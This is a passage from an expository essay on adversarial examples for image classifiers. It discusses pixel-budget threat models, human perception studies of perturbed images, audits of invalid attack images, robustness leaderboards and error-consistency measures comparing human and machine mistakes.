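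Superposition is another possible explanation for the result of the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate mixtures of individually useful features, and that a new network can learn from those mixtures. If so, the new network's success does not prove that the altered cat image contained evidence of a dog that people could not see. The original network's internal signals may have interfered with one another, which looks much more like a defect. Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial images, but say that no explanation is widely accepted.

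### Attackers who have no need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues object that small pixel budgets represent no real danger. They argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem, in which the attacker receives a random photograph and may change it only slightly. Real attackers can often choose their own starting picture, and many have no reason to be subtle.

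Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The stream must remain watchable, but it can look altered, because its viewers want it to get past the software and will tolerate a cropped picture, a wide border or footage filmed from a television screen. Similarly, someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person needs the victim to be recognisable, but the pictures can be visibly altered.

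Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five groups by the limits they face. The first group must make changes that nobody could detect beside the original. The second need only preserve the original's content, as the pirate does. The third can submit anything that looks like a genuine input. For example, a person who wears a mask to fool a face-recognition system may look like anyone, provided the mask is not obvious. The fourth can use any picture that contains the required content, such as a cat, and the fifth has no limits. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a set of limits for security reasons to describe at least one plausible attacker who would face them.

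As far as size is concerned, this objection implies that the tests are too easy on machines. Most of these attackers can make any change the small budget permits and many that it doesn't. A classifier that scores well at 4/255 may still fail when a pirate adds a border, so the score makes the classifier look safer than it is.

The tests can also be too hard because they usually assume that the defender builds a classifier first and the attacker then studies it, often with full access to its weights (a white-box test). If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them, which Gilmer and colleagues call a significant advantage. A company that keeps its weights secret and updates its classifier every week might fairly object that a white-box test exaggerates its risk. That objection is about what the attacker knows, so it would apply equally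 to a test that allowed large, obvious changes.

Gilmer and colleagues also limit their criticism to work that claims to improve security. They recognise other reasons for studying small perturbations, such as understanding how well a model generalises or how closely it resembles biological vision.

### Why the answer should not change

Security aside, the argument for small pixel budgets is simple. A classifier correctly labels a photograph "cat". The photograph is then changed too little to affect what it shows, so "cat" is still the right answer, and the classifier is wrong if it now gives a different one.

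This argument doesn't depend on how people perform on the altered picture. People only have to establish what the original shows. The contest with people was unfair because the change is invisible, but here that helps the test, because it guarantees that the original label is still correct. With larger changes, somebody would have to check that the label still fits.

A small budget is also a minimum requirement. If the changes allowed by a small budget, $\Delta_{\text{small}}$, are all among those available to a freer attacker, $\Delta_{\text{large}}$, then

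$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta_{\text{small}}} L(x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta_{\text{large}}} L(x+\delta, y)$$

where $L$ is the loss. The freer attacker can do at least as much damage. Failing the small test therefore implies failing the larger one, as long as both attackers know equally much about the classifier. Passing the small test implies very little about the larger one. This answers part of Gilmer and colleagues' complaint, since a pirate who doesn't need to be subtle may still find a subtle change the easiest way past the software. It does not justify calling a classifier secure because it has passed.

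The third advantage is control. Two laboratories that use the same pictures, norm and budget can compare their results without recruiting human participants. For some classifiers, researchers can also prove that no change within the budget will alter the answer. They can't prove this for every disguise or camera angle, because no one can specify the full set.

The principle cannot apply to every possible picture, however. Suppose a classifier never changed its answer when pixel values moved by 8/255 or less. Any picture can be turned into any other in 32 such steps, because $32 \times 8 = 256$, so the classifier would give every picture the same answer. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs must change its answer somewhere between them, and a tiny alteration to a picture at that point can change the answer. The requirement is reasonable only for pictures that lie well inside their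 class, such as clear photographs of cats. In Kindermans and Staats's test with curves, a pixel attack made a standard network fail even far from the boundary, which is the kind of failure the minimum requirement is meant to catch.

Meeting the requirement can also make a classifier much less accurate on unaltered pictures. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained classifiers to distinguish 200 species of birds. A standard ResNet50 got 73.7% of unaltered pictures right, but only 0.15% under attack at a budget of 1/255. Robust training by Mądry and colleagues' method raised the score under that attack to 27.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 34.6%. A birdwatching app would be much worse off with the robust classifier, since nobody has any reason to attack the app and random noise of this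 size does almost no harm.

Their own method loses less accuracy on unaltered pictures. It leaves the most informative parts of each picture unperturbed during robust training, in the hope of preserving some of the fragile but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. One version reached 57.2% accuracy on unaltered bird pictures and 44.0% at a budget of 1/255. This fits the theory, but leaving parts of the picture alone also weakens the training attacks, which might raise ordinary accuracy even if the theory is wrong. At the larger budget of 8/255, that version scored 1.6%, compared with 4.6% for the standard robust method.

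### How visible a pixel budget is

The argument from invisibility applies to a particular test only if people can't see the changes. Redgrave and Czajka also tested this, with 330 people recruited online. Each participant said whether each of 50 bird photographs had been altered. The photographs were five versions of ten pictures, each 224 by 224 pixels, with one version unaltered and the others perturbed with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255.

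People almost always missed the alteration at 1/255. They noticed it more often than not at 4/255, the standard budget for ImageNet, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Four fifths of the pictures were perturbed, so a participant who answered "altered" every time would have done even better, but the low rate at 1/255 shows that most people did not do this.

The participants had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for, so ordinary viewers would probably notice less. Even so, the results weaken the claim that the usual tests are unfair because people can't see the changes. On pictures of this size, the claim fits a budget of 1/255 much better than one of 4/255 or 8/255. People who notice a strange pattern over a photograph and still name the cat have coped with a perturbation they could see. At 1/255 they have hardly anything to cope with, but the standard ResNet50 already fails on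 nearly every bird.

Redgrave and Czajka favour small budgets on practical grounds. They regard perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255 as more dangerous than larger ones because a human operator supervising the classifier may notice a visible perturbation but not an invisible one. This argument depends on somebody looking at the pictures, and visibility makes no difference to the boxing pirate's automated opponent.

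The same pixel budget is more visible in some pictures than in others. A change of 4/255 will probably stand out more in a clear sky than in gravel, though its L-infinity size is the same in both. *SCOOTER*, by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), gives broader evidence that numerical measures are a poor guide to what people see. It covers six attacks with no pixel budget. Three change an image's colours, and three use an image generator to redraw parts of it. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of 4/255, so small perturbations would seldom have fooled it.

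Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They did not see the two versions side by side.

| Attack | Fooled the target network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Correlation between looking real and fooling other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
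| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| DiffAttack (generator) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| AdvPP (generator) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| ACA (generator) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.07 |

Fazlija and colleagues had decided to treat an attack as imperceptible if the two average ratings differed by no more than 0.2, but the smallest gap was 1.1. Earlier papers had described these attacks as hard to notice, often based on automatic measures of image quality. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 such measures with the human ratings. The best correlation for any attack was 0.46, and most were far lower. For NCF, the best measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which had a correlation of only 0.15. This ratio is the average squared change per pixel value on a logarithmic scale, so it is closely related to the L2 norm.

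For the transfer result in the last column of the table, Fazlija and colleagues counted how many of four other networks each altered picture fooled. That number had almost no relationship to how real the picture looked, so neither is a good guide to the other. If the changes that mislead many networks were also the ones people notice most, pictures that looked more real should have fooled fewer networks.

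These correlations are limited because people rated nearly all the NCF pictures close to the bottom of the scale, and 92% of the SemAdv pictures fooled none of the other networks, which left little variation to correlate. The study also measured whether a picture looked altered, not whether it pushed people towards the wrong class, and it did not test perturbations within a fixed pixel budget. It is therefore better evidence against using a formula to predict what people will notice than against any particular budget. The minimum requirement still holds, because it needs only a limit small enough to leave the label correct, and that limit need not match what people can see.

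### Putting human judgment into the test

An alternative is to drop the pixel budget and let people decide which pictures are fair. In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers do not have to start from a given photograph or stay close to it. A classifier loses only if it makes a confident mistake when human labellers agree on what the picture shows.

Each condition answers one of the objections to small budgets. Attackers have the freedom that Gilmer and colleagues wanted, and the labellers exclude pictures that are unclear or show nothing recognisable. Because only confident mistakes count, a classifier can decline a strange picture, as a careful person might. This requires a further rule about ordinary pictures, because otherwise a classifier could avoid losing by never being confident.

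The contest still doesn't count human errors, however. It excludes any picture the labellers disagree about, and if a picture misleads them all in the same way, it treats their shared answer as correct. Tests that use invisible perturbations leave out human errors too. The contest is therefore a good way to find inexcusable machine errors, but it can't show how often people and machines misclassify the same pictures.

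Fazlija and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of an adversarial image. The label that people choose most often must be the same for the altered picture as for the original. This is less strict than requiring people to agree, so the condition can still hold if 90% of people call the original a cat and only 51% call the altered version one. A test could record that drop and treat the machine's error differently depending on how large the drop is, which a simple count of correct labels would not allow.

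The main drawback is cost, which Fazlija and colleagues put at about $293 for one human study. They tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024, as a substitute for about $4.90, and it rated the cruder attacks much as people did. But it recognised only 29% of the AdvPP pictures as altered and gave them an average rating of 0.50, compared with −0.52 from people. It was least reliable on the attack that people also found hardest to spot, which is where a substitute would be most useful.

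A compromise would keep the pixel budget but set it by measuring how people respond. Researchers could increase the perturbation until viewers' responses change, though they would first have to choose which response matters. For Redgrave and Czajka's bird images, the level at which half of viewers notice an alteration is below 4/255. The level at which viewers stop recognising the object will usually be much higher.

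In a small pilot for *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) asked five people to name CIFAR-10 pictures. They got 85% of unaltered pictures right, 81% after random noise with an L2 size of 2.5, and 50% after noise of size 5. Both amounts are larger than the usual budgets for these pictures, which allow an L2 size of at most 1.74. The percentages are very approximate because there were only about 19 judgments at each level of noise, and a calculated perturbation may affect people differently from random noise.

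A budget set at the smallest change people can detect would keep the test close to the minimum requirement. A budget near the point where people begin to misrecognize images would make the test harder, but people would take the same test and could fail it too. Both thresholds depend on the screen, the viewing distance and the type of picture, so a single number such as 8/255 would not work in every case.

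### When the label survives and the picture does not

Small budgets reveal only one kind of failure, in which the answer changes although the picture has hardly changed. Borji's main subject is the reverse, in which the picture becomes unrecognisable and the answer stays the same. The attacker looks for a picture $x'$ that satisfies

$$\|x' - x\|_2 > \epsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the original label and $\epsilon_l$ is now a minimum size for the change. The method takes small steps that reduce the loss for the original label and pushes the picture outwards whenever it comes too close to the original.

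On CIFAR-10, the network kept the right label for every picture with almost complete confidence, even when the changes were about as large as the picture's own content. To a person, these pictures dissolve into coloured noise. The human results from Borji's pilot were as follows:

| L2 size of the change | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
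| People correct | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People who answered "cannot tell" | 7% | 6% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| Human judgments | 40 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 12 |

Borji designed a larger human study but did not carry it out. The pilot's five participants made 260 judgments, including those on pictures with random noise. The 8% in the last column is one correct answer out of 12, and people did about as badly with random noise of the same size, at 5%. The pilot shows that people find the most heavily altered pictures very hard to recognise, but it is too small to locate the point at which recognition fails.

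Most of Borji's evidence comes from using other networks as substitutes for people. At the largest change, a second network named 48.5% of the pictures correctly and the vision-language model CLIP named 24%, compared with 8% for people. Even allowing for the tiny sample, the networks seem to overestimate human accuracy, so conclusions about people that rest on them alone are uncertain.

A correct label can still count as a failure here, because it seems to depend on a signal specific to one network. The network may be detecting a real pattern that people can no longer see, as Ilyas and colleagues' theory would allow. But if that pattern were a general sign of the object, other networks should be able to use it too. A second network kept the label for only about 10% of moderately altered ImageNet pictures and for none of the most heavily altered ones. This is unsurprising, since the attacker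 used the first network's own gradient to keep the label in place.

Standard robustness tests would not reveal this problem, because a classifier can resist small perturbations and still keep its label when the object has gone. One robustly trained network got 45% of pictures right under an ordinary attack, but under the reverse attack it kept its label on every picture, just as the undefended network did. Across the models Borji tried on CIFAR-10, resistance to small perturbations had almost no correlation with resistance to the reverse attack.

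The reverse attack also shows that scoring people and machines by the original label alone can mislead. By that measure, the network beats people by 92 points on the most heavily altered pictures. People answered "cannot tell" for most of them, which is the most sensible response to coloured noise, but the score counts it as a mistake.

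## Whether the altered picture fools people or shows something else

Scoring answers against the original label can be unfair to machines as well as to people. Suppose someone erases part of the loop of a handwritten 9 so that it looks like a 4, and both a classifier and a group of people read it as "4". Both answers are wrong by the original label, but it seems more natural to say that the digit has changed and "4" is now correct. If so, the classifier has made no error, and there is no need to defend it by pointing out that people give the same answer.

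Some attacks on robustly trained models change what the picture shows. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on robust training, gives examples from the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues. When allowed to make large enough changes, the attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and the middle left of an 8 to make a 3.

Few people would call "4" an error there. Photographs are harder to judge. In the two studies with the most striking evidence that people and machines respond alike to altered photographs, the changes may have fooled people or may have made the photographs show something else.

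### Perturbations from robustly trained models

Gaziv and colleagues perturbed photographs using a standard ResNet50 and three robust versions of it, trained against L2 perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online. In each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen with no masking pattern, and then nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. People chose the category that best described the picture, with no time limit.

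Perturbations from the standard model hardly affected people. Those from the model trained at a budget of 3 had an enormous effect. At an L2 budget of 30, untargeted perturbations moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. Targeted ones led people to choose the intended category 60% of the time, where guessing would give about 11%. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect. (These percentages include a correction for careless answers, which the team estimated from trials with plain circles and triangles.)

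The pictures had 150,528 values on a scale of 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a budget of 30 changes each value by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077 \approx \frac{20}{255}$$

which is five times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues call the budget low for two reasons. People still recognise objects after random noise of this size, and two unrelated ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart.

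The team also tested a second robust network on the pictures, trained in the same way from a different random start. Disrupting people took a perturbation about twice as large as the one that disrupted this network to the same degree. The team had not used this network's gradient to make the pictures, so the comparison is fairer than one with a network under direct attack. It suggests that people are more robust than machines to this kind of perturbation, but only modestly.

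Increasing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse, unlike some of the errors in the 2018 experiment. But 800 milliseconds allows only two or three glances, and the team did not test what people say after studying a picture for a minute.

### Two readings of the same result

Gaziv and colleagues present these pictures as evidence of a weakness in human vision, including undetected "bugs" in people's visual processing. They count an answer as an error if it differs from the label of the unaltered photograph. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, cites the same experiment as evidence that attacks on robust models can produce "invalid" pictures, which show no clear object or an object of the wrong class. If people answer "bird" to an altered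 photograph of a turtle, the first interpretation is that they failed to see the turtle, and the second is that the picture no longer shows one.

The essay on robust training contains both readings. It describes attacking a robust classifier as finding the smallest change in what an image "really" looks like to people, but later calls the results attacks on us.

A further test by Gaziv and colleagues favours the view that the altered picture shows something else. They started from random noise instead of a photograph, and people chose the target category 70% of the time. Because the noise contained no animal that people could have failed to recognise, the perturbation must have added at least a rough suggestion of the target. They note, however, that the method often failed to make convincing pictures of some animals from noise.

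A follow-up project, *L-WISE* (2024), supports the same view. It used robust models to perturb photographs towards their correct class, which made them easier for people to recognise. It is not an illusion when a dog looks more like a dog because its dog-like features are clearer. If a perturbation towards "dog" adds dog features to a photograph of a dog, it presumably adds them to a photograph of a cat as well.

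The small perturbation budget is weak evidence that the altered picture fools people rather than showing something else. Erasing part of a 9 can turn it into a different digit while leaving most of the pixels unchanged, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what people notice. A better argument is that people may still be able to see the original if they look at the picture differently. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* advises readers to squint, or to stand far from the screen, to see how similar the altered versions of one photograph are. If a viewer can see the turtle again by stepping back, the picture still shows a turtle to some extent.

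Some of the pictures may show both animals. Gaziv and colleagues also aimed perturbations at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and people could often recognise features of each in the resulting pictures. A picture altered from turtle to bird might likewise contain a bird-like pattern over a still-visible turtle. Someone with nine buttons has to pick one animal, so their answer doesn't show whether they also saw the other. Unlimited time and buttons for "both" and "neither" would help show which animals people saw.

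### An audit of one model's failures

Bartoldson and colleagues did give people unlimited time. They had trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 93.68% of unaltered pictures right and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a budget of 8/255. The model therefore failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures when attacked. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these pictures at home or in the office over several days, and marked their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 labelled the pictures too.

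The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Otherwise it was invalid. They called an invalid picture deceptive if most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, and ambiguous if it showed no object clearly. They put the deceptive share at 39% of the 727 invalid pictures, or about 284. The failures therefore divide as follows:

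| The model's failures | Pictures | Share of 2,629 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 72% |
| Invalid and deceptive | about 284 | 11% |
| Invalid and ambiguous | about 443 | 17% |

Judged by the original label, about one in nine of the model's failures was an error that people shared. In nearly three quarters of the failures, the original object was still recognisable by the team's rule, so the change to the picture doesn't excuse the model's error.

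The 11% is probably a little low. Suppose two people wrongly say "dog", as the model did, but the third is confident that the picture shows a cat. The rule counts this picture as valid, so it is not among the 284, although most of the people shared the model's error. The published figures do not show how often this happened. They imply that the average person got about 83% of the valid pictures right, so people found even these fairly difficult.

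The rule could also let through pictures that no longer show their class. If all four raters guessed at random among the ten classes, at least two would hit the original label about 5% of the time. If a picture looked halfway between a cat and a dog and each rater chose one by tossing a coin, it would pass 69% of the time:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 - 4\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{11}{16} \approx 0.69$$

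However, the attack does not explain every invalid picture. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even when unaltered. The three people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right, 25% less than for the clean versions, so they misread more than one in ten of the clean ones too. The model misclassified 6.32% of the unaltered test set, so it would have got about 632 of the 2,629 wrong without any attack.

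The raters are the study's main weakness. Three were colleagues who knew the dataset and knew the pictures had been altered, so they were not typical viewers. The fourth was a machine that recognised only 44% of the pictures, yet its vote could decide whether a picture counted as valid. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people are few and have published some of the pictures as an online quiz. They also point out that the attacks targeted the model, so the human scores show how often the original class was still visible, not how well people would do against attacks aimed at them.

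### What happens to the score without the invalid pictures

Removing the 727 invalid pictures leaves 9,273. The model's 7,371 correct answers are then a larger share of the total, and its score rises from 73.71% to

$$\frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} \approx 79.49\%$$

Bartoldson and colleagues see this as a fairer measure of progress towards human performance. They estimated the human score by assuming that people would recognise all 7,371 pictures the model got right, then adding the number of remaining pictures that the average person recognised.

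| | All pictures | Without invalid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid pictures raises the scores of both people and the model by about six points, so those pictures explain almost none of the gap between them. Removing them still makes the test more sensible, since neither should be marked wrong for failing to see a horse in a picture that now shows a dog.

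The raters never saw the 7,371 pictures that the model got right, so their judgments could only raise the model's score. An attack might have changed what people see without changing the model's answer, and the model would then get credit for a wrong answer because it matched the original label. The human estimate assumes that people would get all of these pictures right, which makes it an upper bound, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

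The share of invalid pictures also depends on the model under attack. Gaziv and colleagues found that a standard classifier is usually fooled by perturbations that mean nothing to people. A robust classifier resists these, so a successful attack has to alter the picture in ways more likely to matter to people too. As models become more robust, more of their remaining errors may therefore be excusable, or not errors at all. A list of invalid pictures made for one model could be wrong for another.

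Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar human limit by a different method. They trained models of many sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack, close to the human estimate of 90.46%, and the team attributes the limit to invalid pictures. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from attacks on a single model and includes people's mistakes on valid pictures. Few developers will be able to test the limit soon, because the team estimates that matching people with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

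### The current record

In April 2026, the same model still led RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, with its original score of 73.71%. RobustBench does not remove invalid pictures, and it ranks models by the lowest score that any known attack has produced. MeanSparse, a modified version of the model, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%, the figure Bunzel lists, but it is second because a different attack reduced its score to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), a robustness study, also ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first.

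The record has thus stood for about two years. On the leaderboard, the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, and an ordinary classifier scores zero. If the human estimate is roughly right, models can still improve before invalid pictures become the main obstacle.

### A disputed defence

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) offers a second piece of evidence that attacks within the standard budget can change what people see. The note defends a classifier that Fort designed with Balaji Lakshminarayanan. The classifier processes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network.

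Critics had reported that their attack could reduce the model's accuracy almost to zero. Fort found a mistake in their code, which they confirmed. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change the picture by up to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise.

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the classifier within the proper limit. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two images from the successful attacks. The model had mistaken a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same ones as the model. Fort concludes that some "successful" attacks may have altered the features that both people and machines use to recognise the object.

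This is an anecdote, as the note gives no count of the audience's answers and doesn't say how Fort chose the two pictures. The short list of options may also have helped. The anecdote does at least show that the effect Bartoldson and colleagues found isn't limited to their three raters or their model.

The critics' corrected evaluation puts it in proportion. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, kept every perturbation within 8/255 and used a separate program to check the finished pictures. They found that the defence's random noise and its way of combining predictions had made the gradient misleading, so that standard attacks got stuck. When they built perturbations on a version that simply averaged the predictions, and averaged the gradient over many random copies, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10.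 On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. They used 100 pictures from each collection. (Fort measured just over 20% on CIFAR-100, but for the stronger version.)

Only some of the perturbations had a clear meaning, such as one that turned a cat into a dog. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating meaningful-looking perturbations as a sign of robustness, since this defence produced them and still failed on most pictures. Similarly, people's agreement with a model on two pictures does not excuse its other errors, which may be less understandable. Somebody has to check those one by one.

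### Who decides what the picture shows

Whether an answer is an error depends on which label is right, and there are at least three ways to decide that. Suppose a model labels an altered photograph of a cat "dog". Three people look at the same picture for as long as they want. Two of them also answer "dog", while the third is sure it shows a cat.

| Source of the label | Label for this picture | Score of Bartoldson and colleagues' model |
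|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | Cat | 73.71% |
| Unhurried viewers, by the audit's rule | Cat | 79.49%, without invalid pictures |
| Majority vote | Dog | About 76.6% |

The last figure is a rough calculation that credits the model for the 284 deceptive pictures but still counts the ambiguous ones as failures. There would be no gain if the majority of people had also switched to a new class for 284 of the pictures that nobody checked.

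The original photograph doesn't depend on how people respond to the altered version, so using it as the standard allows for the possibility that everyone is fooled. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Almost everyone gives the same wrong answer, but a ruler shows that the lines are equal. The original photograph plays the same role as the ruler. However, it only records what the picture showed before it was altered. If someone redrew a 9 as a 4, the correct answer by this standard would still be 9.

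Training a model to keep the original label on altered pictures can even teach it to be wrong, because it learns to ignore changes that people consider decisive. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describes adversarial images whose true label changes while the model's answer stays the same. Robustly trained classifiers were more vulnerable to these than undefended ones, even within the usual kind of limit on pixel changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested this on handwritten digits. A robust model agreed with human labellers on only 60% of digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand, the latter no better than chance. Bartoldson and colleagues found a possible source of such errors in their own training pictures, where an attack had made a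 horse look partly like a dog but the picture was still labelled "horse".

A majority vote avoids this problem and is sometimes the only option, as with the generated pictures that Reznik and colleagues used, which had no original photograph to consult. Ten people judged each picture, and the majority answer among the other nine matched a given person's answer about 86% of the time, which is reliable enough to be useful. By this standard, each of the four robust models under attack was right about half the time, even on pictures where all ten people agreed. The average had to be about 50%, because each picture set two models against each other and only one could match a given person. But none of the four did better than the others, as a model could have done if it had responded to the pictures more as people do.

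The weakness of a majority vote, as in the contest Brown and colleagues proposed, is that the majority is right by definition, even when most people make the same error. A majority would also vote that the two lines are unequal. The result also depends on how long people look, since a majority might say "dog" after 200 milliseconds and "cat" after a minute.

Unhurried viewers can help settle whether an altered picture fools people or shows something else. An error is something that a closer look could correct. If people who study the altered picture can find the cat, then those who said "dog" were wrong, however many there were. If nobody can find it, it makes more sense to say that the picture now shows something else. It is therefore reasonable for the audit's rule to keep a picture valid when one viewer is confident and two others disagree, although a single confident viewer can also be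 wrong. The rule would be more convincing with more viewers, including some who didn't know that the pictures had been altered.

A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that people may have adversarial weaknesses of their own, so human labels don't guarantee correctness either.

The correct label for an altered picture depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose an attacker alters an airport X-ray so thoroughly that the classifier labels a gun as a hairdryer and every guard sees a hairdryer, however long they look. That label describes the picture correctly, but there is still a gun in the bag. A security test should keep the original label, because the scanner is used to find out what is in the bag. A test of whether a classifier labels pictures as people do should use the judgment of unhurried viewers. Either test would be more informative if it also recorded how many viewers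 still saw the original object and how many gave the same answer as the classifier.

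## Whether people and machines err on the same pictures

People shared about 11% of one model's failures in the CIFAR-10 audit. Such counts are rare. Most comparisons report only how often people and machines are wrong, not whether they are wrong about the same pictures.

### Agreement beyond chance

Some overlap between their errors will arise by luck, so a useful measure has to subtract it. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed one called error consistency. Two observers label the same pictures, and each answer counts only as right or wrong. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on a share

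$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most that was available:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Statisticians know this formula as Cohen's kappa and use it to compare human raters.

Suppose both observers are right 90% of the time. By chance they would agree on $0.81 + 0.01 = 82\%$ of the pictures. If they actually agree on 88%, the score is $0.06/0.18 \approx 0.33$. Out of 100 pictures, each gets ten wrong, and four of those errors are on the same pictures, compared with one expected by chance. The score would be 1 if they shared all ten errors and about −0.11 if they shared none. Most of the 88% agreement comes from easy pictures that both get right.

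Two observers with different accuracies cannot reach a score of 1. Suppose a person gets 95 pictures out of 100 right and a classifier gets 60. Even if the classifier misses all five pictures that the person misses, they agree on only 65, where chance would give 59, and the score is 0.15. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low scores between people and networks at least partly to such differences in accuracy. This complicates using the score to study how networks see. It matters less for judging whether human error excuses a machine's, because the person still got 35 of the classifier's 40 missed pictures right.

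Error consistency also ignores what the wrong answers were. Two observers who miss the same ten pictures score 1 even if one calls them all trucks and the other dogs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) criticises the measure for this and replaces it with one based on the probability each model assigns to each answer. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposes misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers give the same label to the pictures they both got wrong, again with a correction for chance.

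### Networks resemble each other more than they resemble people

Geirhos and colleagues applied their measure to sixteen standard networks and to people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. The pictures were not adversarial. They included line drawings, silhouettes, and photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. These are some of the average scores for the mixed pictures, of which each observer judged 1,280:

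| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections, and its designers meant it to imitate the part of the brain that recognises objects. But its errors matched people's no more closely than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The match between the networks' errors and people's was also near zero on line drawings and somewhat higher on silhouettes.

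Chance can move the score of two unrelated observers of equal accuracy by about 0.05 either way on 1,280 pictures, and by about 0.15 on the 160 line drawings. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) deals with this problem. The differences among the three networks' scores with people therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.07 and 0.33 is too large for chance to explain, and so is the resemblance between networks. Geirhos and colleagues warn that combining several such networks may help less than hoped, because they tend to err on the same pictures.

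Newer models come closer to people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, used a benchmark of 17 experiments of this kind, on which the best published score was 0.31. Blurring the pictures given to a large model raised its score from 0.28 to 0.37, which by their account halves the remaining gap between machines and people. They attribute the improvement to blurring because it removes the same fine detail that human vision loses in a 200-millisecond glimpse. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have come from differences in what people and models could see rather than in how they judged it. But the blurred model resembles a hurried viewer, and the experiment gives no evidence that it would also resemble someone with a minute to look.

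A classifier can score low on consistency because it makes fewer errors than people. Wolff and colleagues point out that it must roughly match human accuracy to reach the highest consistency. Li and colleagues found scores between 0.15 and 0.45 on the artificial distortions of LAION-C, where the best models beat most people.

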